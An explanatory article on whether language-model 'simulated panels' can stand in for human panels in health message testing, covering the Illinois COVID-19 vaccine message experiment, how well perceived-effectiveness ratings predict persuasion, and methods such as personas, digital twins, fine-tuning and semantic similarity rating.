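# Can language models replace human panels in health-message testing? The survey tests that would have to show it

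## What a message-testing panel does and what a model would have to reproduce

Message testing means showing draft messages to members of the intended audience before release, to choose among the drafts or improve them. Health agencies do this before campaigns on subjects such as vaccination and smoking. The respondents often belong to a panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take surveys. Since 2022, researchers have also had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, answer surveys as if they were panel members, and several companies now sell the results. A set of these answers is a simulated panel. Whether it can replace a human panel depends on what the human panel does.

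### A vaccine campaign in Illinois

In the week of 30 November 2020, shortly before the first COVID-19 vaccines reached the American public, Illinois tested five short messages on 2,512 adults. "Effective" said that the vaccine is proven to work. "Normal" promised a faster return to everyday routines, and "Together" a faster return to family and friends. "Healthy" stressed protection for oneself and one's loved ones. "Science" said that doctors trust the vaccine and national public health agencies support it. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen message or, in a control group, none. Everyone then said how willing they were to get vaccinated as soon as they could.

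In its summary of the research, the State of Illinois put "Effective" first, followed by "Normal" and "Healthy". "Science" was the most likely to make people less willing to get vaccinated. Two weeks later, a second survey, of 2,067 adults, was used to identify the people a message might persuade. This "movable middle" was defined as everyone who said they were somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely or neither likely nor unlikely to get the vaccine. The group made up 46% of adults and had higher shares of young people, women, low earners and Black adults than the state as a whole. In this group, 63% trusted doctors for COVID-19 information, compared with 80% of those already very likely to get the vaccine.

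The campaign decisions followed in March 2021. In a press release, *Illinois Launches $10 Million Public Awareness Campaign to Encourage Vaccinations* (2021), the governor led with how well the vaccines had worked in trials. Two of the first five ads were titled "Eficaz" ("Effective") and "Normalidad" ("Normality"), which matched the themes of the two best messages. The campaign featured public health experts and COVID survivors because the research had found that people trusted them. According to StateScoop's *How data guided Illinois' COVID-19 vaccine awareness campaign*, the money went to ZIP codes with low vaccination rates. One state guide for local health departments, *Strategies to Build Vaccine Confidence*, told them to emphasize effectiveness and the return to normal. Another, *How to Talk About the COVID 19 Vaccine*, warned that mentioning science or government bodies "can be ineffective,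 according to research".

### Panels, ratings and experiments

Panels differ in how they recruit. A probability panel selects people at random from a list that covers the population. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organization, draws home addresses at random and mails invitations, and nobody can join without one. An opt-in panel takes whoever signs up, usually for rewards. It costs less but is more exposed to bots and to people who click through for the money. In a Pew Research Center *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, the organization's head of methods, says that the two kinds may agree on the opinion of all adults, but that opt-in polls have produced wrong figures for young adults and for rare behaviors. Errors about young adults matter to a campaign whose movable middle leans toward 18- to 34-year-olds. Weighting, which counts some respondents more than others until the sample matches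 known population totals, can correct the share of young people in a sample, but it can't guarantee that those who signed up resemble those who didn't.

Tests also differ in what respondents do. In a rating study, they read a message and score how convincing or helpful they find it, a measure researchers call perceived message effectiveness. One person can rate a dozen messages in a sitting, and the study needs no comparison group. In a randomized message experiment, researchers randomly assign who sees which message, then compare an outcome such as willingness to get vaccinated. A message's treatment effect is the average outcome among people who saw it minus the average among those who did not. Researchers can measure this effect without asking respondents to judge the message, and even if respondents don't notice its influence.

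Illinois ran an experiment, though it measured intention to vaccinate, not actual vaccination. *Evaluating the CommsCompanion AI Tool for Public Health Messaging* describes a recent experiment that the research organization NORC ran on a probability panel. About 1,000 US adults answered questions on health, saw either AI-assisted or traditional messages at random, and then answered more questions. This design compares the two kinds of content with each other. Every group saw messages, so the effect of either kind can only be estimated from the change in answers from before to after.

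Researchers have studied separately how far ratings predict effects. There is at least reason to doubt people's own accounts of what sways them. Civis Analytics, the data firm that worked with Illinois, reports in *How to Talk About the COVID-19 Vaccine* that people named safety as their biggest concern about the HPV vaccine, but that talking about safety was still the wrong strategy.

Campaigns buy advertising for particular audiences, so they want results by group, but human tests have too few people in each group to give precise ones. The Illinois summary gives the effect of "Effective" as +7% among women, +10% among Latino adults and +6% among adults aged 35 to 49. Women are the only one of these groups among the four over-represented in the movable middle. Rough arithmetic suggests that small samples explain the missing results. With 2,512 people split across six test conditions, about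 420 saw each message. If around half of them were willing to get vaccinated, a simple comparison with the control group has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. If a sixth of the sample was Latino, only about 70 Latino adults saw each message, and the margin for them grows to about 17 points. A statistical model that combines information across groups can narrow these margins, but it requires assuming that the groups behave somewhat alike.

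One remedy is to recruit extra members of the groups that matter, as the message test behind the Rockefeller Foundation's *Vaccine Confidence* (2021) did with Black and Latinx respondents and healthcare workers. Another is to use a very large sample. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioral science to policy, ran five trials and 15 focus groups, then tested four vaccine messages on 20,000 people in a final trial. Few local agencies can run tests like these. Maxson and Pagan (2025), in *Pilot Testing Immunization Messaging*, cite a survey in which 44% of local health departments rated their ability to test messages as poor or fair.

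### The simulated panel

A simulated panel is appealing because it costs little and never runs out of respondents. The idea goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues, whose paper *Out of One, Many* came out in 2022 and appeared in a journal in 2023. They used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. For each of thousands of real participants in American surveys, they wrote a short first-person description that included details such as ideology, party, race, sex and age, and had the model continue as that person. They called the result a "silicon sample".

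Argyle and colleagues reasoned that a model on its own mixes people's backgrounds in whatever proportions its training text contained, which skews P(V), its overall probability for each vote V. If the backgrounds come from a representative survey instead, the overall figure will be right, provided that the model has the right P(V | B), the probability of each vote given a person's background B. They coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the patterns inside a model mirror those in human groups, and examined it on words that partisans use about each other, on votes, and on correlations between survey answers. None of their three studies tested a persuasive message against a control group. For message testing, the model would also need the right P(Y | B, m), the probability of each answer Y given the background and the message m that the person has just read.

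By 2026 simulating survey respondents had become a business. The firm Aaru simulated all the respondents for Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), which reported that 51.1% of Black respondents were extremely concerned about maternal mortality, against 28.8% of white respondents, and that majorities in every audience trusted physicians and nurses. Illinois had chosen its messengers using figures of this sort. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) cited the findings, and its editors later updated the story to note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. The poll-averaging site 50+1 (2026) responded by refusing all such polls. It pointed out that increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 50,000 adds no new information about the public, only more draws from the same model. The same post mentions $100 million raised by Simile, a start-up that predicts human behavior, and a product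 from the survey company Qualtrics that combines human and synthetic panels.

Established pollsters differ in how they treat simulated opinion. KFF, which polls on health, does not model it. Pew won't report it either, though it has studied what it calls an "emerging method" in Smith (2026), *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. YouGov sells digital twins, simulated respondents each built from one real panel member, together with checks by the members themselves. Gallup has worked with Simile to build simulated respondents from interviews with about 1,000 of its panel members. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter rule out using them for published population estimates but see potential in testing "how different groups might react to novel stimuli" before a full study, which is very close to message testing. Researchers at the University of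 Wisconsin–Madison say one possible use of the simulation they are building is to screen large numbers of health messages before any human sees them.

Some objections to simulated polls carry less weight in message testing. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast, and sees nothing wrong with using a model to make a forecast. A health department choosing between "Effective" and "Science" mostly wants a forecast, and it could accept a good one that a model produced without surveying anyone. The difficulty is specifying what the model has to forecast.

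### What "standing in for the panel" can mean

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American association of pollsters, notes that evaluations are starting to focus less on whether a model matches the average answer to one question and more on whether it reproduces relationships in the data. For message testing, it helps to distinguish six results a model might have to reproduce, because the decisions in Illinois drew on different ones.

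The easiest result for a model to reproduce is the **average rating**. If people give a draft an average of 3.8 out of 5, the simulated panel should too. That would help an agency with twenty ideas choose which five to test, which is roughly the stage before the Illinois experiment began.

The movable middle consists of people who chose one of the three middle options out of five, so measuring its size required knowing how answers were spread across the options. A model that had every simulated adult answer "neither likely nor unlikely" might get the average right and still put the movable middle at 100% instead of 46%.

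The state learned from **differences between groups** whom to address and which messengers to use. The movable middle skewed young and trusted doctors less than the likely takers did.

Illinois needed only the **ranking** of the five messages to pick a lead message, and a model can get that order right even if all its numbers are wrong. But a ranking doesn't show whether the top message works better than no message, or whether the bottom one does harm. Illinois needed each message's **treatment effect** against the control group to find that out. These effects can be very different from what levels of trust would suggest. Doctors were the movable middle's most trusted source, yet the message about doctors' trust in the vaccine was the most likely to backfire.

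The last target is the **difference in the treatment effect between groups**, which matters once an agency sends different messages to different audiences. It is easily confused with a difference in the groups' answers themselves. In an earlier national test by Civis Analytics, on 3,954 people, women, people without a college degree and people on lower incomes started out less willing to get vaccinated. Yet the same message, the story of a healthy young American who died, worked best in every group, with an effect of 5% overall and 7% among people earning under $75,000. Starting willingness alone would have shown which groups to reach, but not which message to send them.

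A model can hit some of these targets and miss others, for reasons that are mostly arithmetic. Let e(m, g) be the model's error for group g after message m, meaning its average answer minus the human average, with m = 0 for no message. The error in the treatment effect within group g is then

e(m, g) − e(0, g).

Any error that is the same with and without the message cancels. A model that makes everybody 15 points too willing gets every average wrong and every effect right. For the difference in effects between groups g and h, the error is

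[e(m, g) − e(0, g)] − [e(m, h) − e(0, h)].

Errors that depend only on the group or only on the message now cancel, leaving the error in how a particular group responds to a particular message. Checking overall averages won't reveal that error, and neither will checking the gaps between groups before anyone has read a message.

Invented numbers make this concrete. Take two groups of equal size and the percentage willing to get vaccinated:

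| | No message | "Effective" | "Science" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, group A | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| People, group B | 40 | 50 | 34 |
| People, both groups | 50 | 56 | 50 |
| Model, group A | 60 | 66 | 60 |
| Model, group B | 40 | 46 | 40 |
| Model, both groups | 50 | 56 | 50 |

The model reproduces the overall figure in every column, the 20-point gap between the groups at the start, the average effect of both messages and their ranking. An agency that could afford only one ad would correctly choose "Effective". An agency buying a separate ad for each group would also send "Effective" to group A, even though "Science" works three times as well there, and the model's results would not show that "Science" drives group B away. A human test the size of the one in Illinois might not reveal the mistake either. Splitting its sample in half between the groups leaves about 210 people per group and message,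 and a margin of error of nearly 10 points on each effect.

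## How well human ratings predict which health messages work

Large experiments are expensive, so many agencies collect ratings of perceived message effectiveness (PME) instead. Developers of simulated panels can check their models against these ratings cheaply, but the check is useful only to the extent that the ratings predict which messages work.

### Two kinds of rating question

*Development of the UNC Perceived Message Effectiveness Scale for Youth* (Noar, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2023) describes a short scale for rating ads against smoking and vaping. After watching a vaping ad, teenagers rate how much it makes them worry about what vaping will do to them, makes them think vaping is a bad idea, and discourages them from vaping. The answers run from "not at all" (1) to "a great deal" (5), and the perceived message effectiveness (PME) score is their average. All three questions measure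 effects perceptions, which are people's judgments of how the ad affects them. Other scales measure message perceptions, which are judgments of the ad itself, such as whether it is informative or grabs attention, and a teenager can find an ad very informative without wanting to vape any less.

Noar and colleagues tested their scale on 623 teenagers from a national probability panel. Each watched one ad from The Real Cost, a US Food and Drug Administration campaign, and one control video of neutral facts in black text on a white screen. The campaign ads scored higher, and the scale worked equally well across demographic groups. Teenagers who gave higher scores had more negative attitudes toward tobacco and were less open to using it, though these correlations were modest (0.14 to 0.37 in size).

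Outscoring text on a white screen is an easy test for a professional ad. An agency usually has to choose between drafts that are all fairly good, and the scale is weaker there because a person who gives two ads the highest possible score hasn't shown which is better. About a third of the teenagers picked "a great deal" on any given question, even though the researchers had chosen the answer options to reduce crowding at the top.

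### Evidence that ratings predict effects

Six studies of anti-smoking messages followed people after they rated the messages. Across these studies, ratings of perceived message effectiveness (PME) had an average correlation of 0.26 with later intentions to quit and 0.20 with quitting behavior. A correlation of 0.20 means that the ratings account for about 4% of the variation in behavior.

How well ratings predict a message's effect seems to depend on what raters are asked. In a study of smokers who watched anti-smoking television ads, 26% said within three weeks that they had cut down or tried to quit. Smokers' ratings of an ad's effect on themselves predicted who would report this, but their ratings of the ad itself did not.

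Researchers tested both kinds of question in a randomized trial of The Real Cost vaping ads with 1,514 Americans aged 13 to 17 who vaped or were open to it. One group watched three ads about health harms, another watched three about addiction, and a control group watched three neutral videos about vaping. Each group watched all three of its videos in each of three weekly sessions and took a final survey a week later. The main outcome was susceptibility to vaping, measured as the average answer to three questions, such as whether they might vape soon.

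| | Real Cost ads | Control videos | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects perceptions, first session (1–5) | 3.89 | 2.91 | 0.89 |
| Message perceptions, first session (1–5) | 4.28 | 4.03 | 0.34 |
| Susceptibility to vaping, last survey (1–4) | 2.18 | 2.36 | −0.17 |

Both kinds of rating correctly predicted the direction of the ads' effect. The ads scored higher than the control videos, and they made teenagers less susceptible to vaping. But effects perceptions tracked susceptibility much more closely. In a statistical model, they accounted for all of the ads' effect on it, while message perceptions accounted for 17%. Another problem with message perceptions is that teenagers gave 4.03 out of 5 to plain text about matters such as how manufacturers make vapes.

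The comparison between the two sets of real ads is closer to the choice an agency faces. Teenagers gave the health ads higher effects perceptions than the addiction ads (3.99 against 3.80), a difference too large to put down to chance. Susceptibility at the end was slightly lower in the health group (2.16) than in the addiction group (2.21), which agrees with the ratings but could easily be chance. The difference is 0.05 standard deviations, and a simple comparison would need about 6,300 teenagers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that ratings can predict which of two campaigns will work better, though it is good evidence that they can distinguish a campaign from no campaign.

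### Picking the better of two messages

The evidence on that second task is much less encouraging. A 2018 review gathered 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The higher-rated message was also more persuasive in 58% of the pairs, which was not significantly better than guessing. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rank by rating and their rank by effect was −0.05, or practically zero.

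*Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* reports a similar figure for commercial advertising. Copy testing, in which consumers respond to ads before release, identified the better of two ads in 59% of pairs. Expert judgment did so in 55%, and scoring the ads against a list of persuasion principles did so in 75%. These results are only loosely comparable, though, because the study counted an ad as better if more people remembered it the next day.

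Ratings can predict who will quit smoking and still fail to show which ad works better, because the two findings involve different correlations. The first is between the rating a person gives and how much that person changes. The second is between a message's average rating and how much change the message causes. Neither correlation determines the other, as an invented example shows. Six smokers each see one of two ads and rate it out of 10.

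| | Rating of ad A | Chance of quitting after A | Rating of ad B | Chance of quitting after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed smoker | 4 | 5% | 3 | 10% |
| Wavering smoker | 6 | 15% | 5 | 20% |
| Smoker about to quit | 8 | 25% | 7 | 30% |
| Average | 6 | 15% | 5 | 20% |

Across the six people, ratings and chances of quitting correlate at 0.83. But ad A has the higher average rating even though ad B produces more quitting, so an agency that relied on the ratings would run the less effective ad.

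In this example, the correlation across people comes from how ready each smoker already was to quit. The same may happen in real studies, because smokers who plan to quit tend to find anti-smoking ads convincing and are also more likely to quit afterwards. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the ads had no effect. Boynton, Sanzo and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived effectiveness of objective elements of vaping prevention messages among adolescents*, had 1,501 teenagers rate vaping prevention ads. In their statistical models, the baseline rating was 3.77 among teenagers who hardly needed the ads because they neither vaped nor were open to it, and 3.05 among current vapers, the hardest group to persuade.

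Many validation studies can't separate the two correlations. In *Perceived effectiveness rating scales applied to insomnia help-seeking messages*, Suka, Yamauchi and Yanagisawa (2017) asked 600 Japanese adults to rate a message urging people with lasting sleeplessness to see a doctor. Each extra point of persuasiveness was associated with about four times the odds that a person said they would seek help. But the three versions of the message scored about the same, so the study can't show whether ratings identify the better one. Suka and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare messages.

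*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a study that used ratings to measure how persuasive targeted ads were, defends PME against its critics by citing the Real Cost trial. The trial only partly answers the critics, because participants saw three ads at a time and the effect of each ad was not measured separately. The researchers also measured susceptibility in the same teenagers who rated the ads.

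A better reply comes from studies that use a group's average rating of an ad to predict how individual viewers respond, because a viewer's own readiness to quit can't explain that result. In one study, smokers saw four ads drawn at random from a pool of 100 and then stated their intentions. The random draw is a strength, but the smokers stated their intentions after seeing all four ads, and an agency wants to know about each one.

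Ratings may predict somewhat better than the 58% suggests. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that message designers face, such as whether to describe the gains from acting or the losses from not acting, and found that these choices make little difference to persuasiveness. When two messages are nearly equal, an experiment will often get their order wrong. Suppose the true difference is 0.05 standard deviations, the gap between the two sets of Real Cost ads, and 100 people see each message. The better message will then come out ahead only 64% of the time, so even a flawless pretest would appear to be wrong in more than a third of such pairs. Sampling error in the 151 pairs also matters. A simple calculation gives a range of about 50% to 66% for the true rate. An agency would lose little, however, by choosing wrongly between two messages as close as those in the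 example.

Agencies can measure people's intentions in an experiment, as Illinois did, instead of asking them how persuasive a message is. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies of 22 message variations and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. This supports measuring intentions, but not asking people which message they find convincing.

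### How much of a rating is noise

Even if average ratings predicted effects perfectly, a panel could only estimate those averages. The standard error of an average, roughly its typical sampling error, is the standard deviation of the individual ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters. If 24 people rate each message on a five-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard error is 1.1/√24 = 0.22. For the difference between two messages with separate raters, it is √2 times as large, or 0.32, so the two averages must differ by more than 0.6 points to be statistically distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Having the same people rate both messages helps because harsh and generous raters then affect both averages alike.

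An analysis of seven studies in which adult smokers rated anti-smoking messages suggested about 25 ratings per message as a fair balance between accuracy and efficiency. That is enough to find the clear failures in a large batch, but not to rank the best drafts. In *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use*, the top message warned that smoking and vaping raise the risk of heart disease. It scored 4.06 for discouraging smoking, and the next two scored 4.00 and 3.99, each with a margin of error of about 0.23. For discouraging vaping, the third message, about formaldehyde, scored 0.02 points higher than the heart disease message.

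Collecting more ratings per message does not always make it possible to rank similar messages reliably. Boynton and colleagues collected between 40 and 54 ratings for each of 220 ads. The standard deviation across all the ratings was 1.34, which gives a standard error of about 0.19 per ad. The ads' average ratings ranged from 1.93 to 4.57, so the best and worst were easy to tell apart. But with so many ads in that range, neighbors in the ranking were on average about 0.01 points apart, too close to rank reliably. Comparisons between types of ad were more precise because each type pooled many ratings. For example, ads about the chemicals in vapes scored 0.42 points higher than others, with a margin of error of 0.04.

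Subgroup averages can be too imprecise to test a model against. If six of the 24 raters are young women, their average rating has a standard error of 0.45 points. A half-point difference between them and another group of six could easily be chance, so a model that doesn't reproduce it might be right.

### What noise does to a model's score

Test-retest reliability measures how closely results repeat. For message testing, the useful version correlates the average ratings that two panels from the same population give the same messages. The 0.95 that Noar and colleagues report for their scale instead measures how closely its three questions agree within one sitting. People can answer three similar questions consistently even if a new panel would rank the messages differently.

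Reliability limits how well any model can appear to do. Write the panel's average for a message as H = T + E, where T is the average the whole population would give and E is sampling error. The reliability of the panel's averages is the share of their variance that comes from T. Since a model can't predict random error, its correlation with H is lower than its correlation with T:

observed r = true r × √reliability.

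The table applies this to invented drafts whose true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, and different people rate each draft.

| Raters per message | Standard error | Reliability | Highest correlation a perfect model would be expected to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

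With 24 raters, then, even a perfect model could correlate with the panel at 0.80. A second human panel of the same size would reach only 0.64, because it has its own sampling error. A model can therefore agree with a panel better than another panel does without detecting anything that the raters missed.

Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. An observed correlation of 0.60 with a reliability of 0.64 implies a true correlation of 0.75. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* used this kind of correction when it combined 40 results and reported a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes. Underestimating the reliability inflates the corrected correlation and makes the model look better than it is. The model's answers may also vary from run to run, which adds a second reliability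 to the formula. Homan, Korn and colleagues point out in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that estimates of a model's reliability usually rest on a few responses per item at most.

A simulated panel can average out its random error by producing more answers. If it did so and matched the population's true average rating of every draft, it might choose the more persuasive message slightly more often than a human panel, because some of a human panel's mistakes come from small samples. But it would still favor any message that people overrate, and its simulated non-vapers would still give vaping ads the highest ratings.

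## How a language model is turned into a simulated panel

To build a simulated panel, researchers first choose the people to imitate. For each person, they give a language model a description of that person and the draft message, then collect an answer. They then combine the answers. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The panel may imitate the wrong people, or it may give the wrong answers for the right people. Weighting can fix the first problem if the panel includes every kind of person, but fixing the second requires answers from real people.

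### Writing the persona and the prompt

Researchers usually base the simulated panel members on respondents to an existing survey, as Argyle and colleagues did. Having a language model invent them is easier but riskier. Tigre and Souto cite work by Li and colleagues in which simulated opinions drifted further from human ones as a model wrote more of the persona.

A prompt for one person in a test of a flu message might read:

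> Answer as the following person would. You are a 34-year-old Black woman living in Peoria, Illinois. You finished high school, work part-time in a shop and have a household income of about $30,000. You think of yourself as a Democrat.
>
> You have just read this message from your county health department: "Flu can put healthy people in the hospital. The vaccine is free at any pharmacy."
>
> How likely are you to get a flu vaccine in the next month? (1) Very unlikely (2) Somewhat unlikely (3) Neither likely nor unlikely (4) Somewhat likely (5) Very likely (6) Don't know
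>
> Reply with the number only.

For the control group, the researcher deletes the second paragraph of the prompt, which contains the message. The model carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, so the same simulated woman can be tested with every message and with none, which is impossible with a real person. But small choices in the prompt, even the order of the facts, can change the answer.

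The sixth option, "don't know", is easy to leave out. A real person who has never thought about flu vaccination can skip the question, but a model told to reply with a number has to pick one from the list. If the list has no "don't know", the results will show an opinion for everyone, including people who have none.

Personas can also lead models to stereotype people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey. They gave the personas to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The facts in the persona explained 19% of the variation in the human answers, but produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average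 answer of people who shared the profile, but at only 0.28 with the answer of the person described. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. Some real women who fit the description in the flu prompt get the vaccine every year and others never do, but a model tends to give them all the answer it associates with the description.

### Whether a persona helps at all

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested whether prompts with a persona work better than prompts without one. They took American participants in the World Values Survey and had two models answer 31 of its questions, with and without eight facts about each person, such as age, education, income and religion. This gave more than 70,000 person-question pairs.

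The personas made almost no difference overall. The share of answers that exactly matched the real person's went from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B, and neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would match 27.3%. Accuracy changed much more on a few questions, sometimes for the better, as when both models became more accurate about confidence in the United Nations. The largest shifts tended to occur in small demographic groups, where they are hardest to tell from noise.

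Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 does little better with demographic facts alone, although it is much stronger than both of these models, which are small and far behind the current best. This suggests that the result is not just a matter of model quality. In the latest version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report that Opus 5.5 matched 60.4% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Giving everybody the most common answer in the sample would have matched 59.3%.

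Requiring exact matches is a strict test of a persona. Eight facts about a woman aren't enough to predict her exact answers, and a model could get many individuals wrong while getting the average of each group right. Still, these results rule out the assumption that a detailed description by itself makes the answers more accurate.

### Digital twins

A digital twin adds the person's own earlier answers to the prompt. Many twins rely on the public dataset described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), which contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions on subjects such as personality, economic preferences and reasoning. Participants took 2.42 hours on average to answer them.

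Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They gave the same questions to the people's digital twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. They also computed the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers for each outcome.

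| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Demographic facts and all earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Adding the earlier answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Suppose two demographically similar people rate something 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins' answers show who gave the higher rating. Switching to other models did not help much, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.23.

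Park and colleagues had more success. They paid 1,052 Americans $60 each, a total of about $63,000, to complete a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer, plus surveys and experiments. With the interviews and survey answers in the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% of participants' answers to questions that were not in the prompt, compared with 60.4% when it was given demographics instead. When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

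The two studies used different models and measures, but part of the gap probably comes from how much the source material overlapped with the test questions. Even after Park and colleagues removed duplicated questions, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. The 19 new studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, which a personality test reveals little about. If this explanation is right, a twin built for testing vaccine messages needs the person's earlier answers about health, and a general-purpose twin may be little better than a demographic persona.

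A test on real marketing messages was less encouraging. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), adding transcripts of AI-led interviews made the twins' comments on mailers, commercials and product claims more like those of real people. An agency with several drafts needs to rank them, but the improvement in ranking the claims was small enough to be chance (p = 0.21), as was the improvement in predicting ratings (p = 0.086).

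Shorter interviews and existing survey answers could both reduce the cost. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy from interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Panel companies already hold years of answers, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) proposes building twins from these records. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does this with 6,276 members of a Dutch panel, using their answers from before 2023 to build the personas and their later answers to check them.

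### Fine-tuning on human responses

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples, in this case real people's answers. This changes the model itself, so the prompt can stay short. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, the largest dataset for this purpose that covers experiments across the social sciences. It contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments, all from an American program that runs studies on nationally representative samples. Each record gives a person's demographics, what the person saw, the question and the answer. A message test produces similar data. Developers can also fine-tune on health responses alone.

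Kolluri and colleagues trained their models, called Socrates, on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. They measured the distance between the predicted and real spread of answers, where 0 means identical. Their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, scored 0.151. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored 0.205, no better than spreading its answers evenly across the scale (0.203). OpenAI's larger GPT-4o scored 0.174 without fine-tuning. Because of sampling error in the human data, the best achievable score is about 0.125.

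Its accuracy for individuals fell at the same time, from 72.9% to 69.5%. The two results are compatible. Suppose a group's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5. A model that always answers 3 misses each person by 1.2 points on average, while one that draws its answers at random from the correct spread misses by 1.6, even though only the second model reproduces the group's spread.

The gains were much larger when the model was trained on other versions of the same experiment. After a smaller model was trained on three-quarters of the conditions (the different things participants were shown), the distance between its predictions and the actual answers in the remaining conditions fell from 0.219 to 0.063. An agency that has tested ten vaccine messages with the same question is in a similar position when it writes an eleventh. But some of this gain may come from learning how people usually answer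 that question. That would make the predicted averages more accurate without improving the predicted treatment effects, because an effect is a difference between conditions and an error shared by all of them cancels out.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove the need for information about individuals. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions they wanted to predict. The model matched 75.2% of answers when it had each person's interview and survey, and 62.2% when it had demographics instead.

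| Method | Human data it needs | Cost in published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic persona | Background facts, which existing surveys supply | Almost nothing |
| Digital twin | A long interview or many answers from each person imitated | 2 to 2.4 hours per person |
| Fine-tuning | Answers from many other people, ideally to similar messages and questions | 2.9 million responses for Socrates, though gains leveled off at about 10% of each study's participants |

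Ten percent of the participants in an average SocSci210 study is about 190 people, a sample that many agencies could afford. Kolluri and colleagues suspect that the gains leveled off so early because their models are small.

### Obtaining an answer

The simplest way to get a rating is to ask for a number, as in the flu prompt, but the numbers tend to bunch together. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, asked models how likely simulated consumers were to buy personal care products, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models typically answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most real consumers had answered 4 or 5.

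Another approach uses the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next one, so a researcher can read off the probability of "4" and of "5". *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers, using 32 million simulated responses to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Reading answers from the probabilities worked poorly, partly because a model may be about to start with "My answer is", which makes the first token uninformative. The results also depended heavily on how the options were labeled and ordered.

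Asking the model to state a percentage for each option worked best for matching the answers of groups. Forcing it to choose one option was among the best methods for matching the answers of individuals. Letting the model reason at length before answering did not consistently improve the results. These findings come from ten open models and political questions, so an agency would still have to check which method suits its own models and questions.

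### Free text and semantic similarity rating

Maier and colleagues avoid asking for a number. In their method, semantic similarity rating, the simulated consumer replies in a sentence or two. A second kind of model, an embedding model, turns the reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five anchor sentences, one for each point on the scale. The method then measures how similar the reply is to each anchor (s₁ to s₅) and converts the similarities into shares:

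share of rating r = (s_r − lowest s) / (sum of all five differences from the lowest s).

Suppose the woman in the flu prompt replies, "I'd probably get it, since it's free and there's a pharmacy near my work." With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| Anchor sentence | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "I definitely won't get it" | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0% |
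| 2: "I probably won't get it" | 0.34 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 3: "I might or might not get it" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 19% |
| 4: "I'll probably get it" | 0.52 | 0.22 | 42% |
| 5: "I'll definitely get it" | 0.46 | 0.16 | 31% |

Her average rating is 4.0. In practice, Maier and colleagues average the shares over six sets of anchors.

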